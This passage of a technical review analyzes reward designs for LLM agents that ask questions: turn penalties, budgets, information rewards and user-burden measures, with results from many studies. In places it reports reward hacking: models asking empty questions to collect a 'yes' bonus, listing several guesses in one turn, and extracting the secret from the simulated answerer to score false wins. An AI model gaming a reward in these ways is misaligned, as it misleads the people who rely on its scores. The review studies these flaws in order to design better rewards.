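| Gradual reduction of successes only | 7.8% | 4.32 |
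| Negative reward for overspending | 16.1% | 6.00 |
| Adjustable penalty for any overspending | 3.1% | 7.46 |
| Cut off at the limit | 6.6% | 7.56 |
| Gradual penalty beyond the limit, straight line | 3.1% | 14.01 |

Most of the comparisons come from a single training run, so the ranking of the top few rules isn't reliable. The larger differences between rules are more informative, but they also need to be replicated.

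The negative reward generally gave the best compliance but led to fewer successes. Suppose a model near the limit will either finish in time, with probability p, or go over. Stopping now counts as a failure and earns 0. Under the zero-reward rule, continuing earns p on average, so the model should always continue. Under the negative-reward rule, continuing earns p − (1 − p) on average, so the model should stop unless p is above one-half. Lamb and colleagues likewise suggest that the penalty makes the model hesitant near the limit.

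This conflict should be weaker in a guessing game, because the player can stay within the limit without giving up. The player can always use the last permitted turn to make a guess, which has some chance of being right.

Letting attempts run past the limit for zero reward worked better than cutting them off, even though both rules reward only success within the limit. If another attempt at the same task succeeds in time, training makes the actions in the late attempt less likely, including those beyond the limit. Cutting an attempt off saves computing time but leaves no later actions to train on. Designers of question games usually cut attempts off, so letting them continue may be worth testing there.

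The straight-line gradual penalty may have done poorly because it was too small. A late success always earned at least 0.5, so a model that needed more turns still gained by taking them, even though the evaluation counted late successes as failures. With the adjustable penalty, if every attempt in a group goes over the limit and fails, they all receive the same penalty and the model learns nothing from them. Adding a gradual penalty ranks those attempts by how far they went over, which probably explains why the combination did better.

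Penalizing every turn from the start brought no clear gain over the zero-reward rule. This is close to a direct comparison between a turn penalty and a limit, but the success measure gave no credit for unused turns, so the penalty might still have shortened attempts.

### Telling the model how much is left

Lamb and colleagues stated the total limit in the prompt and reported how much remained after every turn. With a limit of 36 steps, the untrained models still completed only 37% and 19% of AppWorld tasks in time. After training under six different limits, the best versions did better at those limits and at most limits they hadn't seen.

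The 9-billion-parameter model also learned to make more app calls per step when it had fewer steps. Three of the trained versions made about 1.9 calls per step under a limit of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 under a limit of 32. A version trained only on success made about one call per step at every limit, although the prompt had advised all the versions to combine calls. A limit on turns in Twenty Questions could similarly encourage questions that name several candidates at once.

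The researchers didn't test training without the running count. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in mathematics in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*. They used a small controller model that guides a larger model through a problem and decides when to conclude, while seeing what percentage of a token limit remains. When they replaced that percentage with random numbers or removed it, the amount of reasoning no longer followed the limit. As they raised the limit, the larger model settled at about 5,000 tokens and 34.7% correct answers with random numbers, and at about 11,000 tokens and 53.9% with no percentage.

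### Giving up early, and a remedy

A penalty for exceeding a limit can teach a model to give up. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a hard problem and fails every time. Three attempts stop within the limit and score 0, while the fourth goes 50% over and scores −0.25. The average is −0.06, so the three that stopped in time score above average, and training makes them more likely, including any that stopped almost immediately.

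A model may give up before the limit because it can't always predict how long its next attempt will take, and quitting is a safe way to avoid the penalty. If it could stop exactly at the limit, it would have no reason to quit sooner, because the remaining turns carry no penalty.

Xia and colleagues penalize wrong answers that leave part of the limit unused. A correct answer within the limit earns 1. A wrong answer loses 0.5 times the unused fraction, so a wrong answer with 60% of the limit unused loses 0.30. They penalize going over the limit at the same rate for right and wrong answers. Deviations of up to 10% in either direction carry no penalty.

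Researchers tested the penalty for unused tokens on competition problems by training one controller with it and another without it. The token counts include the final answer and the controller's own output, so they can exceed the limit on reasoning.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Correct, with the penalty | Tokens used | Correct, without the penalty | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 29.3% | 3,366 | 31.3% | 3,033 |
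| 4,998 | 42.7% | 5,451 | 38.0% | 4,549 |
| 7,498 | 51.3% | 6,711 | 42.7% | 5,463 |
| 9,997 | 60.0% | 8,200 | 46.7% | 5,550 |
| 12,497 | 58.0% | 10,012 | 42.0% | 5,814 |

Without the penalty, the model used barely more than 5,500 tokens even when allowed twice as many, and it was less accurate. The penalty made no useful difference at the smallest limit, where the model had few tokens to leave unused.

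In Twenty Questions, the same formula would subtract 0.375 for a wrong final guess on turn 5 and nothing for one on turn 20. That would discourage premature guesses, but it would also encourage unnecessary questions. Outside the 10% margin, each extra turn reduces the penalty for a wrong guess by 0.025 without lowering the reward for a right one, so even repeating an old question would raise the expected reward of a player who might still be wrong. Unlike extra reasoning tokens, extra questions also need someone to answer them. A fixed penalty for a wrong guess would discourage early guessing without rewarding useless questions, because it doesn't shrink as the game goes on.

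## What models learned under one fixed reward

Most training studies on guessing games use one fixed reward. Comparing the model before and after training shows what changed, but not how much of the change came from the penalty for each question, since practice alone might have produced it. The studies below are therefore case reports of habits that appeared or survived under a known scoring rule. A habit may be asking too many questions, guessing too early or exploiting a loophole, meaning a way to earn reward that the designer didn't intend.

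### One point off for every miss

*LMRL Gym* (2023) deducts 1 point per miss, and a game scores between 0 and −20. This penalty is now mainly of historical interest. Abdulhai and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as players.

The players learned mostly from stored games. GPT-3.5 played both sides of the first 1,000, under instructions that required a guess only on the last turn. The researchers then trained smaller models on those games and had them play 100,000 more, with 158 possible secrets. The asker won 31% of the stored games and scored −17.3 on average, which implies that the average win came at about turn 12.

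| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Stored games | −17.3 |
| Imitates all the stored games | −16.0 |
| Imitates the best-scoring 10% of them | −14.6 |
| Predicts the score still to come, simpler method (MC Returns) | −13.9 |
| Predicts the score still to come, more complex method (ILQL) | −14.2 |
| Learns by playing (PPO) | −14.9 |
| Plays, then imitates its own best games | −16.8 |
| GPT-4, shown a few example games | −13.0 |

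The reward mattered even when the player only imitated stored games, because it determined which games counted as the best to copy. Even the slowest win scores higher than a loss, and 31% of the stored games were won, so the best-scoring 10% were the quickest third of the wins. Copying only those games instead of all of them raised the score by 1.4 points. The best of the trained players gained another 0.7 points by estimating, at each step, how many points it would still lose and favoring the words with better estimates.

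It isn't clear from these scores how often or how quickly the players won. A score of −13.9 could come from winning every game at around turn 15, or from winning six games in ten at around turn 11 and losing the rest. The second player would be faster but much less reliable, yet both would get the same score under this rule. Determining whether a turn penalty makes a model guess too soon requires separate figures for the success rate and the number of turns.

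GPT-4 got the highest score without any training on the reward. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that it had an advantage because the data used to build the simulated answerer came from a related model, GPT-3.5. Even so, its score shows that a model can play efficiently under a turn penalty without learning to do so from the penalty.

### A prize that shrinks slowly

Zhang and colleagues, whose collection of games, the Entity-Deduction Arena, includes GPT-4's search for the guitar, also trained two smaller models. A win scored 1 point, minus 0.02 for each turn after the fifth, so a win on turn 20 still scored 0.70, and a loss scored 0.

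The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The researchers first trained each model to imitate games that GPT-3.5 had won, then used reinforcement learning on games where the secret was an object rather than a celebrity. They limited this second stage to 209 objects that at least one existing model had guessed, so that the model in training had some chance of earning a reward.

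| Model | Objects: games won | Objects: average turns | Celebrities: games won | Celebrities: average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, original | 9% | 19.5 | 6% | 19.6 |
| After imitation | 23% | 18.0 | 15% | 19.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 26% | 17.8 | 16% | 18.8 |
| Vicuna 13B, original | 18% | 18.4 | 22% | 18.7 |
| After imitation | 25% | 18.0 | 23% | 18.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 27% | 17.9 | 26% | 18.5 |

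Most of the improvement on objects came from imitation, which did not use the reward directly. Reinforcement learning then added 2 or 3 percentage points, about as much as scores vary between repeated tests. It mostly made the models more reliable on secrets they could already guess occasionally.

The average number of turns fell slightly because the models won more games, and a lost game counts as 20 turns. The wins themselves didn't get faster. The table implies that the 7B model's wins on objects took about 11 turns both before and after reinforcement learning, and the 13B model's took about 12.

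That is roughly what this reward should produce in a model that wins 25% of its games. Finishing every win one turn sooner would add 0.005 to such a model's average score, while winning one more game in a hundred, on turn 12, would add 0.0086. Speed would affect the score more for a model that won nearly every game.

Before any training on the game, Vicuna 7B already had a bad habit that Zhang and colleagues call early enumeration, so the reward can't have caused it. In a game where the secret was a printer, the model established that the secret was a tool or device and then asked, one use at a time, whether people used it for communication, transportation, construction, entertainment, cooking, cleaning and so on.

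In this game, the model still needed more information and was right to keep asking questions. Its mistake was early enumeration, choosing questions that were likely to get a no and would rule out little when they did. This looks like premature guessing because the model goes into detail too soon. A higher turn penalty would give it a reason to stop, but wouldn't directly teach it to ask whether the device was electronic.

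### A bonus for hearing "yes"

Zhang and colleagues added a second reward during reinforcement learning. Whenever the answer to a question was yes, the model earned a bonus of

max(0.2 − 0.025 × turn, 0)

The bonus is 0.175 on turn 1, falls by 0.025 a turn and reaches 0 on turn 8. The researchers had noticed that losing games contain many guesses that get a no, and they reasoned that an early yes is a sign of progress. They found that the bonus improved the trained models.

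With a larger bonus, starting at around 0.5, the model more often asked trivial questions such as "is it an entity". Everything is an entity, so the answer rules out nothing.

Questions with a guaranteed yes are attractive because they earn twice the bonus, on average, of questions that split the possibilities evenly, which get a yes only half the time. Seven guaranteed yes answers would earn 0.70 in total under the smaller bonus, the same as a win on turn 20. If the bonus started at 0.5 and the rest of its schedule scaled in proportion, they would earn 1.75, more than the quickest possible win.

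For the first seven turns, the bonus for a yes also exceeds the turn penalty. The first five turns carry no penalty. The sixth and seventh each take 0.02 off the reward for a win, while a yes adds 0.05 on the sixth and 0.025 on the seventh. The model can therefore gain reward by asking an empty question that gets a yes, although this uses up a turn it might need later.

The question "is it an entity" is a loophole because asking it could raise the expected reward under the larger bonus. It looks like over-asking because it is useless for finding the secret.

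In the smaller setting, the models don't seem to have learned to seek yes answers. The number of yes answers per game on objects fell from 5.1 to 4.7 for the 7B model and stayed at 4.5 for the 13B model.

### Ranking games by speed

A training method can favor short games without a turn penalty. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten kinds of task, including Twenty Questions, Battleship and a customer-service game. Their version of Twenty Questions had a limit of 20 turns, with 1,499 secrets for training and 367 for testing.

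The model first played 20 games with each training secret, at a setting that made its questions more varied than usual. It found 84% of the secrets at least once. Training then had two stages:

1. The model learned to imitate the games it had won. For each secret, the researchers kept wins of different lengths, so a slow win was as good an example as a quick one.
2. The model learned from pairs of games with the same secret. The preferred game was the win that took the fewest turns. The researchers drew the other at random from the games that had failed or taken substantially longer, and training made the preferred game more likely relative to it.

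Turn count therefore entered the ranking, but there was no fixed penalty per turn. A win on turn 5 ranks above both a loss and a win on turn 15, and the second stage treats both as the same kind of preference. Under the reward in the Entity-Deduction Arena, however, a win on turn 5 scores 1.00 more than a loss and only 0.20 more than a win on turn 15. A model can learn from a ranking that shorter wins are better, but not how many extra turns a better chance of winning would justify.

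After training, the success rate across the ten kinds of task rose by 47% relative to its original level, and games took fewer turns on average. Tajwar and colleagues interpret the fall in turns as a sign that the model made better choices during the games. That is plausible, but as with Vicuna, average turns can also fall because a model wins more often.

Another test gives better evidence that the model learned more than to finish quickly. The model presses buttons that give rewards at different unknown rates, and it must name the best button after exactly 20 presses, so it cannot finish early. Training only on the other nine kinds of task raised its success rate on this one from 42% to 62%.

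Preferring the fastest win is also risky because that win may be false. GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model that answered the questions, sometimes declared a win that the player hadn't earned. In the city-guessing game, it once gave away the name when the player asked for it, although its instructions forbade this. The same model missed the mistake when it ran a second check in a separate conversation.

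The researchers examined a random sample of 200 successful games from four kinds of task and found 3 false wins (1.5%). The rate may be higher among the games preferred in training, which are the shortest wins out of 20 attempts, because a player can win very quickly by asking for the answer. Rewarding speed therefore strengthens the incentive to exploit this loophole in the answerer.

### Paying for information

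In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) combined a turn penalty with a reward for informative questions. They trained two Qwen2.5 models (7 and 14 billion parameters) on 1,000 secrets from 20 categories. In each game, they gave the model the secret's category and 20 turns.

A correct guess earned 5 points, and any other turn lost 1. A question also earned its expected information gain, from 0 to 1 bit. To estimate the gain, the software had the model list secrets that fitted the answers so far, then calculated how evenly the question would divide them.

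In early trials, the untrained model rarely named a specific candidate. To teach the model to guess, the researchers left out the information reward for the first half of training and added it for the second.

A reward for information alone would have made the reluctance worse. Suppose all the remaining candidates are equally likely:

- With eight left, an even split earns 1 bit and naming one candidate earns 0.54.
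- With four left, an even split still earns 1 bit and naming one earns 0.81.
- With two or three left, naming a candidate earns as much as any other question, but no more.
- With one left, the model already knows the answer, so naming it earns nothing.

This reward never favors a guess over every other question. A model that learned only from information gain could narrow the candidates to one and then keep asking questions, because guessing the answer would give it no new information. The designer has to add a separate reason to guess, through a reward for winning, a turn penalty or a fixed rule. BED-LLM, a program that Hartmann and colleagues used for comparison, needs such a rule. On each turn it has an untrained model propose 15 questions and asks the most informative one, but its programmers also instructed it to guess once fewer than three candidates remain.

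The turn penalty in this experiment had less effect than its size suggests. Training started from a position partway through a game, had the model continue from there eight times, and scored only the next three turns rather than the whole game. The software discounted the second and third turns by a factor of 0.9 each and divided the result so that three ordinary turns add up to −1.

| Outcome within the three turns | Reward, before any for information |
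|---|---|
| Correct guess on the first | 1.85 |
| Correct guess on the second | 1.29 |
| Correct guess on the third | 0.79 |
| No correct guess | −1.00 |

If none of the eight attempts finds the secret within three turns, they all score −1.00. Training compares the attempts with one another, so the penalty cancels and the model learns nothing from it. The reward also doesn't depend on how long the game has already lasted, so a wasted question on turn 4 is penalized the same as one on turn 14. In effect, the first half of training rewarded the model for reaching a correct guess within the next three turns, which gave it a strong incentive to start naming candidates.

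The table gives the share of games won on two categories that the models hadn't trained on, with 100 secrets in each.

| Model | Secrets | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

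Training more than doubled the 7B model's success rate but helped the 14B model much less. The 7B model also named specific candidates more often than before throughout the game, while the 14B model guessed about as often as it had before training. The results don't establish that the 7B model won more because it had learned to guess, since the researchers didn't train a version without the information reward or one without the turn penalty and win bonus. They leave separating the effects of the two to future work.

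The earlier guesses weren't necessarily premature. A wrong guess in this game only uses up a turn, and naming candidates is the best play when two or three remain, as calculated earlier for repeatable guesses. The threshold is nearly the same under the combined reward. For a perfect player with three equally likely candidates left, naming one is worth 2.23 and asking a question that separates them is worth 2.04. With four left, naming one is worth 1.54 and asking a question that splits them evenly is worth 2.04.

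Two published games with the same secret, a honey bee, compare the 14B model before and after training. The untrained model spent 13 of its last 14 questions on kinds of mammal, such as pigs, camels, llamas and rhinoceroses, but never asked whether the animal was a mammal. This is the same early enumeration seen in Vicuna, an older model. The trained model asked first whether the animal was a mammal and won on turn 11.

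When the secret was a fir, the trained 7B model won on turn 16, but it had asked whether the plant was a deciduous conifer and, on the next turn, whether it was an evergreen conifer. The second question was over-asking, since the first answer left almost nothing to learn from it and the model lost a point for asking.

Hartmann and colleagues also tested the models on MediQ, a set of medical cases in which the model questions a simulated patient and then commits to one answer. The model can't take back a wrong answer, so a habit of guessing early could do real damage. The researchers measured how often a model committed to a wrong answer and how often it kept asking questions when it already had enough information to answer correctly.

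| Model | Correct | Committed to a wrong answer | Kept asking unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 46.7% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the game | 47.6% | 33.4% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 54.1% | 20.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the game | 54.2% | 22.2% | 16.4% |

The 7B model, which had learned to guess earlier in the game, became slightly less likely to commit to a wrong diagnosis. The changes are small and go in both directions across the two models, so they don't establish a benefit. They do offer some evidence that learning to guess earlier in a game where guesses carry little penalty doesn't necessarily lead to hasty answers in tasks where a guess is final.

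### Several questions in one turn

All of these rewards count turns, but a turn can hold more than one question, so a model penalized for each turn gains by asking more questions per turn. Lamb and colleagues saw something similar with software agents, which made more app calls per step when steps were scarce.

The clearest examples come from the model that Auzina and colleagues trained with a penalty of 0.05 per turn. In one game the secret was "honeycrisp", and the 4-billion-parameter version won on turn 19 by asking whether the fruit was "a honeycrisp apple, or a McIntosh apple, or a cider apple". Naming the secret among other names was enough to win, as in the honeycrisp game described earlier, which a smaller version won.

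The gain from such lists can be large. Under the LMRL Gym penalty of 1 point per miss, with eight equally likely candidates left, a perfect player who may name only one candidate at a time loses 2.5 points on average. If a question may name three, and any mention of the secret wins, the player can go through the candidates three at a time and lose only about 0.9. With no limit on question length, the best play would be to list all eight at once.

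Naming more candidates in one turn adds no penalty, so raising the turn penalty strengthens the incentive to do it. The incentive remains without a turn penalty as long as turns are limited. In twenty turns, a model that names three candidates per turn can cover 60 instead of 20, without asking anything about what the secret is like.

A question that names several things can be legitimate. Earlier in the same honeycrisp game, the model asked whether the fruit was an apple, pear or orange. The answer was yes, but the game continued and the model still had to find out which. Listing half the candidates in a question is exactly as informative as giving a description that fits half of them. It is a loophole only when a yes to the group counts as naming the secret.

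The model also over-asked in this game. After learning that the fruit was an apple, pear or orange, it asked about bananas, then grapes, then peaches, plums and cherries, and then pineapples, mangoes and kiwis. Five of its next six questions could reveal nothing new if the earlier answer was right, and cherries came up three times. Those five questions reduced its reward by 0.25 points, an eighth of the value of a win. Auzina and colleagues also subtract a full point for a repeated question, but the model worded each question differently, so the larger penalty may not have applied.

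The same model also packed questions together outside Twenty Questions. In the customer-service game about a vibrating car, it found the fault in 10 turns but asked 14 questions, because four of the turns joined two questions with "and". In one, it asked whether the oil was low or dirty and whether the owner had changed it recently, and the simulated customer answered both parts.

It is unclear how much the turn penalty caused this. The version trained by whole-game GRPO had the same penalty but packed fewer names into each question in the published games. It named one place at a time when looking for a city, and at most two car models in the customer-service game. The difference may come from the other part of the reward, the bonus for making the right word more likely. The software calculates that probability from the whole conversation, including the model's own questions, so mentioning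 names close to the secret might raise it regardless of the answer. A handful of games is too few to determine the cause.

Answers can carry extra information too. Twenty Questions limits them to a word, but in the city games a player may get a whole sentence. When the model was looking for Ujjain and wrongly asked about a city in Karnataka, the simulated answerer replied that its home city was known for the Kumbh Mela festival and the Mahakaleshwar temple, which is in Ujjain. The model named the city on the next turn. In such a game, a careless guess can be the quickest way to get a hint, so a low turn count is weak evidence that the model chose its questions well.

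The most direct way to stop a model from listing several guesses in one question is a stricter test for winning. Abdulhai and colleagues required the secret to be the only noun in the question, and Tajwar and colleagues had a second model check that the player had guessed precisely. Taken literally, the single-noun rule would reject a correct guess such as "Is it an instrument called a guitar?" An alternative is to leave the test loose and penalize each candidate named instead of each turn. A list of three would then lose as much reward as three separate guesses, and the model would gain only a lower turn count by combining them.

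## What questions cost real users

*User burden* is the time, effort and annoyance of answering a question. A game's designer can set the turn penalty to any value, but it can stand in for user burden only if the two rise and fall together. Establishing that requires experiments with people.

### What a simulated answerer leaves out

The simulated answerer in a guessing game replies to every question without tiring or leaving, and hard questions take it no more effort than easy ones. Its main flaw is that it sometimes answers incorrectly, about 3% of the time in the Entity-Deduction Arena.

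In more realistic tasks, simulated users are also easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 customer-service tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The same agent served them all, and it succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

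The simulated customers gave more information at once than the human customers and were more polite. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers often just tried another approach. Instructing one model to behave more like the human customers changed some of its habits, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

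A cooperative simulated user can make questions look more useful than they would be with people, because each answer gives more information. This matters less in a yes-or-no game, where the simulated user can add little. Whether or not answers are limited to yes or no, if the simulated user never minds being asked, the designer has to guess how much a real user would.

### A guessing game with people answering

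In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had people answer a program's questions in a game very similar to Twenty Questions. Each participant picked a familiar category of Amazon products and read the description of one product from it. The program then tried to find the product by asking whether particular features or terms were relevant to it, and the participant could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The program chose questions that split the remaining probability as evenly as possible, and after each answer it showed pictures of the sixteen most likely products. Participants could stop whenever they liked.

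The main condition had 53 participants and 1,025 conversations. To create a best case, the program used the correct answer to each question even if the participant answered wrongly. In a second condition, with 48 participants, it used their actual answers.

| | Program used correct answers | Program used people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Median questions answered | 7 | 14 |
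| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Average time per answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Participants who found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Most participants stopped because they had found the product, so the average of 11.4 questions mainly reflects how long the search took, not how many questions people will tolerate. In a questionnaire afterward, about half said they were willing to answer 6 to 10 questions. The number they answered ranged from 2 to 48.

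The second condition is better evidence about patience, because people's mistakes misled the program and searches took longer. Participants answered nearly twice as many questions, but a third of them stopped because they were tired. Many people will apparently keep answering for some time if they have a definite goal, though they like the system less when progress is slow.

These figures are hard to apply to ordinary shoppers because the participants were paid. They were workers with strong records on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, and received $2.50 for completing the study. They had agreed to spend the time and had instructions to find the product, whereas a shopper can close the page. The study therefore probably overstates how many questions shoppers would answer. But the participants had no use for the product, and someone who wanted it might have kept going longer. Zou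 and colleagues had no unpaid group for comparison.

People also made several times as many mistakes as the simulated answerer in the Entity-Deduction Arena, even though they had just read the description and 98% called the questions easy. In the eight-secret game, an error rate of 12.2% would lower from 0.29 to 0.18 the penalty at which an ideal player stops asking, even before allowing for "not sure" answers. Mistakes were no more common late in a conversation than early, so tiredness doesn't seem to have made the answers worse. A small set of questions almost always got wrong answers, which suggests that some of the errors came from how the questions were worded.

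### When a question helps the person answering it

People sometimes prefer an assistant that asks questions, even though a turn penalty counts every question as a loss. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each use an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or having a smart lock installed. For half of the people, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation, and for the other half it guessed their preferences at random and made a recommendation immediately.

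Each recommendation covered three parts of the decision, and each part had a requirement shown on the participant's screen. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one, for example by suggesting a lock that would arrive after the installation deadline.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
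| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Mental demand of judging the recommendation (1–7) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the error in a faulty recommendation | 38% | 30% |

The differences in mental demand and in errors pointed out could be due to chance. Mental demand here refers to the effort of judging the recommendation, not of answering questions. Participants rated the extra effort of answering on a separate item, and the average was low, at 2.8 out of 7.

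Two good questions seem to have helped these users, who were more satisfied with them than without them. But participants also checked the assistant's work less carefully when it asked questions. They spent 26 fewer seconds reading the recommendation and accepted more faulty ones. The effect was strongest in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered, where participants pointed out 23% of the errors, compared with 37% elsewhere. A reward based on satisfaction or on time saved could therefore favor an assistant whose mistakes users are less likely to notice.

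The experiment combined the questions with recommendations that followed the answers, so either could have raised satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues also kept the number of questions at two, so the results can't show when another question becomes a nuisance. The questions were probably better than usual, because the researchers chose each from three candidates using their own ratings, and participants only had to pick one of two prepared answers.

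In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed ratings of how useful people found clarifying questions from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Questions about a specific aspect of a search generally got better ratings than those that asked users to restate what they wanted. In one of the two datasets, raters called 65% of questions with two suggested answers good, compared with 85% of those with five. Clarification was most useful for short and ambiguous searches.

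### Charging for the content of a question

A fixed turn penalty can't distinguish a welcome question from a pointless one. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a measure that can, which they call user-attention cost. The cost of a conversation is the sum, over its questions, of

1 + e + w

Asking a question carries a basic penalty of 1. The penalty for reading effort is e = 1 − r/20, where r is a readability score from 0 to 20. The penalty for avoidable questions is w = 1 − v/10, where v scores the question's value from 0 to 10. A question gets a high value only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it.

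Each question therefore costs between 1 and 3 units. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1.4 units. If an equally readable question asked for a price on the product page and had a value of 0, it would cost 2.2 units.

A language model assigns both scores. It judges the value from the conversation up to that point, without seeing the user's reply or the outcome. In tests on pairs of questions, it agreed with human annotators 90% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

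To check whether the total cost reflected how tiring a conversation seemed, two other annotators read 120 pairs of conversations, each pair about the same task, and judged which was more tiring. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, they chose the one with the higher total cost 75% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 64.5% to 84.9%). In the other 60 pairs, they chose the conversation with more questions only 62.5% of the time, so the number of questions was a weak guide to how tiring a conversation seemed.

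When paired conversations had the same number of questions, most of the agreement with annotators came from the penalty for avoidable questions. That penalty alone matched the annotators' judgments 73.6% of the time. Reading effort alone matched them 57.3% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. But the paired conversations differed little in reading effort, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

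These annotators read conversations with simulated users and never had to answer the questions. Their judgments support the formula's ranking, at least for pairs whose costs differ by half a unit or more, which were the only equal-count pairs in the test. The judgments don't show how tired a user would be, or that an avoidable question is twice as burdensome as a necessary one. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights before collecting any human judgments and didn't fit them to the results.

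### Limits of one to three questions

The same researchers then measured how much a question limit saves, this time with simulated customers only. Eight language models handled 382 tasks in retail, air travel, telecommunications and online shopping. GPT-5.5 played the customers, who opened with a vague request and were told to give details only when asked. The experiment involved no training. The researchers told each model its limit, and the software blocked any optional question beyond it.

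| Question limit | Questions per conversation | Attention cost saved | Task reward (0–100) | Share of reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

A limit of one to three questions kept 86% to 94% of the reward, but these percentages overstate how well the limits worked, because models that couldn't ask any optional questions still earned 72%. Asking optional questions raised the reward from 35.4 to 49.4, and a limit of one lost about half of that gain. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

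The savings also depend on which questions count. The limit didn't apply to exchanges that company policy required, such as identity checks. These averaged about 3.5 per conversation, more than the optional questions. If each one counts as 1 unit, the savings for limits of one, two and three questions fall to 38%, 27% and 17%. The limit also applied to messages rather than individual questions, and models put about two questions in each message, much as the game-trained models packed several guesses into a turn.

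Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. If that amount is λ, the user's overall benefit is

reward − λ × attention cost

On a scale where full reward is 1, a limit of three questions lowers the average reward by 0.028 and the cost from 4.42 units to 2.84. These effects balance when λ, the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost, is 0.028/1.58, or about 0.02. The break-even value is similar for the other limits. Users with a higher λ are better off with a limit, and the rest are better off without one.

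This break-even value of λ reflects how little the extra questions achieved. It isn't an estimate of how much users dislike questions, because the researchers didn't measure λ for any users.

Models also differ widely around the average. In the telecommunications tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With λ at 0.03, the three models that gained the most per unit of penalty did best with a limit of two or three, and the other five did best with a limit of one. Two models can therefore need different limits even if their users dislike questions equally.

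Screening out avoidable questions reduced the burden on users with less loss of reward. Each model checked its proposed questions against a record of the user's earlier answers before asking them. Under the same limits, this reduced the burden by another 13% and the reward by only 0.8 points. The check removed 20% of the least valuable questions and 5% of the most valuable ones. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions at similar rates.

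In the shopping tasks, asking too little was the larger problem. Even without a limit, the models learned only 31% of the requirements that customers had left out of their first message.

All these results could change with different customers. In a smaller test of two models, the researchers used the original customer instructions instead of their own. The cost without a limit fell by 47% for GPT-6-Astra and by 24% for GPT-4.1. They don't know which instructions better match real customers.

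### Training on satisfaction and effort

If the number of questions is a poor guide to burden, a designer could try rewarding a better conversation directly. Rojas-Barahona trained a dialogue system with the reward

R = 5 × (q − 1) − T

where q is the estimated quality of the conversation, from 1 to 5, and T is the number of turns. The best possible quality earns 20 points, the same as success in the standard formula, and each step in quality is worth 5 turns. The quality estimate replaced the reward for success, while the penalty of 1 point per turn stayed in place.

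A neural network estimated the quality from the words of the conversation. It was trained on 400 calls to a Pittsburgh bus information line, in which annotators had rated each of the system's turns. The dialogue system then trained with simulated callers asking about buses. When a request could involve up to four details, such as the origin and the time, both rewards led to 99% success in about six turns. With up to six details, the quality reward increased success from 81% to 97% and shortened the average conversation from 11 turns to 8.9.

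The quality reward worked poorly outside the setting where the network had learned to judge conversations. In a restaurant-search task, the system succeeded 44% of the time with it, compared with 99% under the standard reward. Because all the callers were simulated, the experiment can't show whether people would have found the conversations more pleasant.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a model on the estimated effort of answering and then tested it on people. The model worked on programming and web-research tasks with vague instructions, and could ask a simulated user for the missing details. The penalty depended on the question:

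- A low-effort question, which the user could answer from the original, precise version of the request, had no penalty. If all the questions were of this kind, the model earned a bonus of 0.05.
- A medium-effort question, which the user considered but couldn't answer, lost 0.1.
- A high-effort question, which would send the user off to do work such as reading code, lost 0.5.

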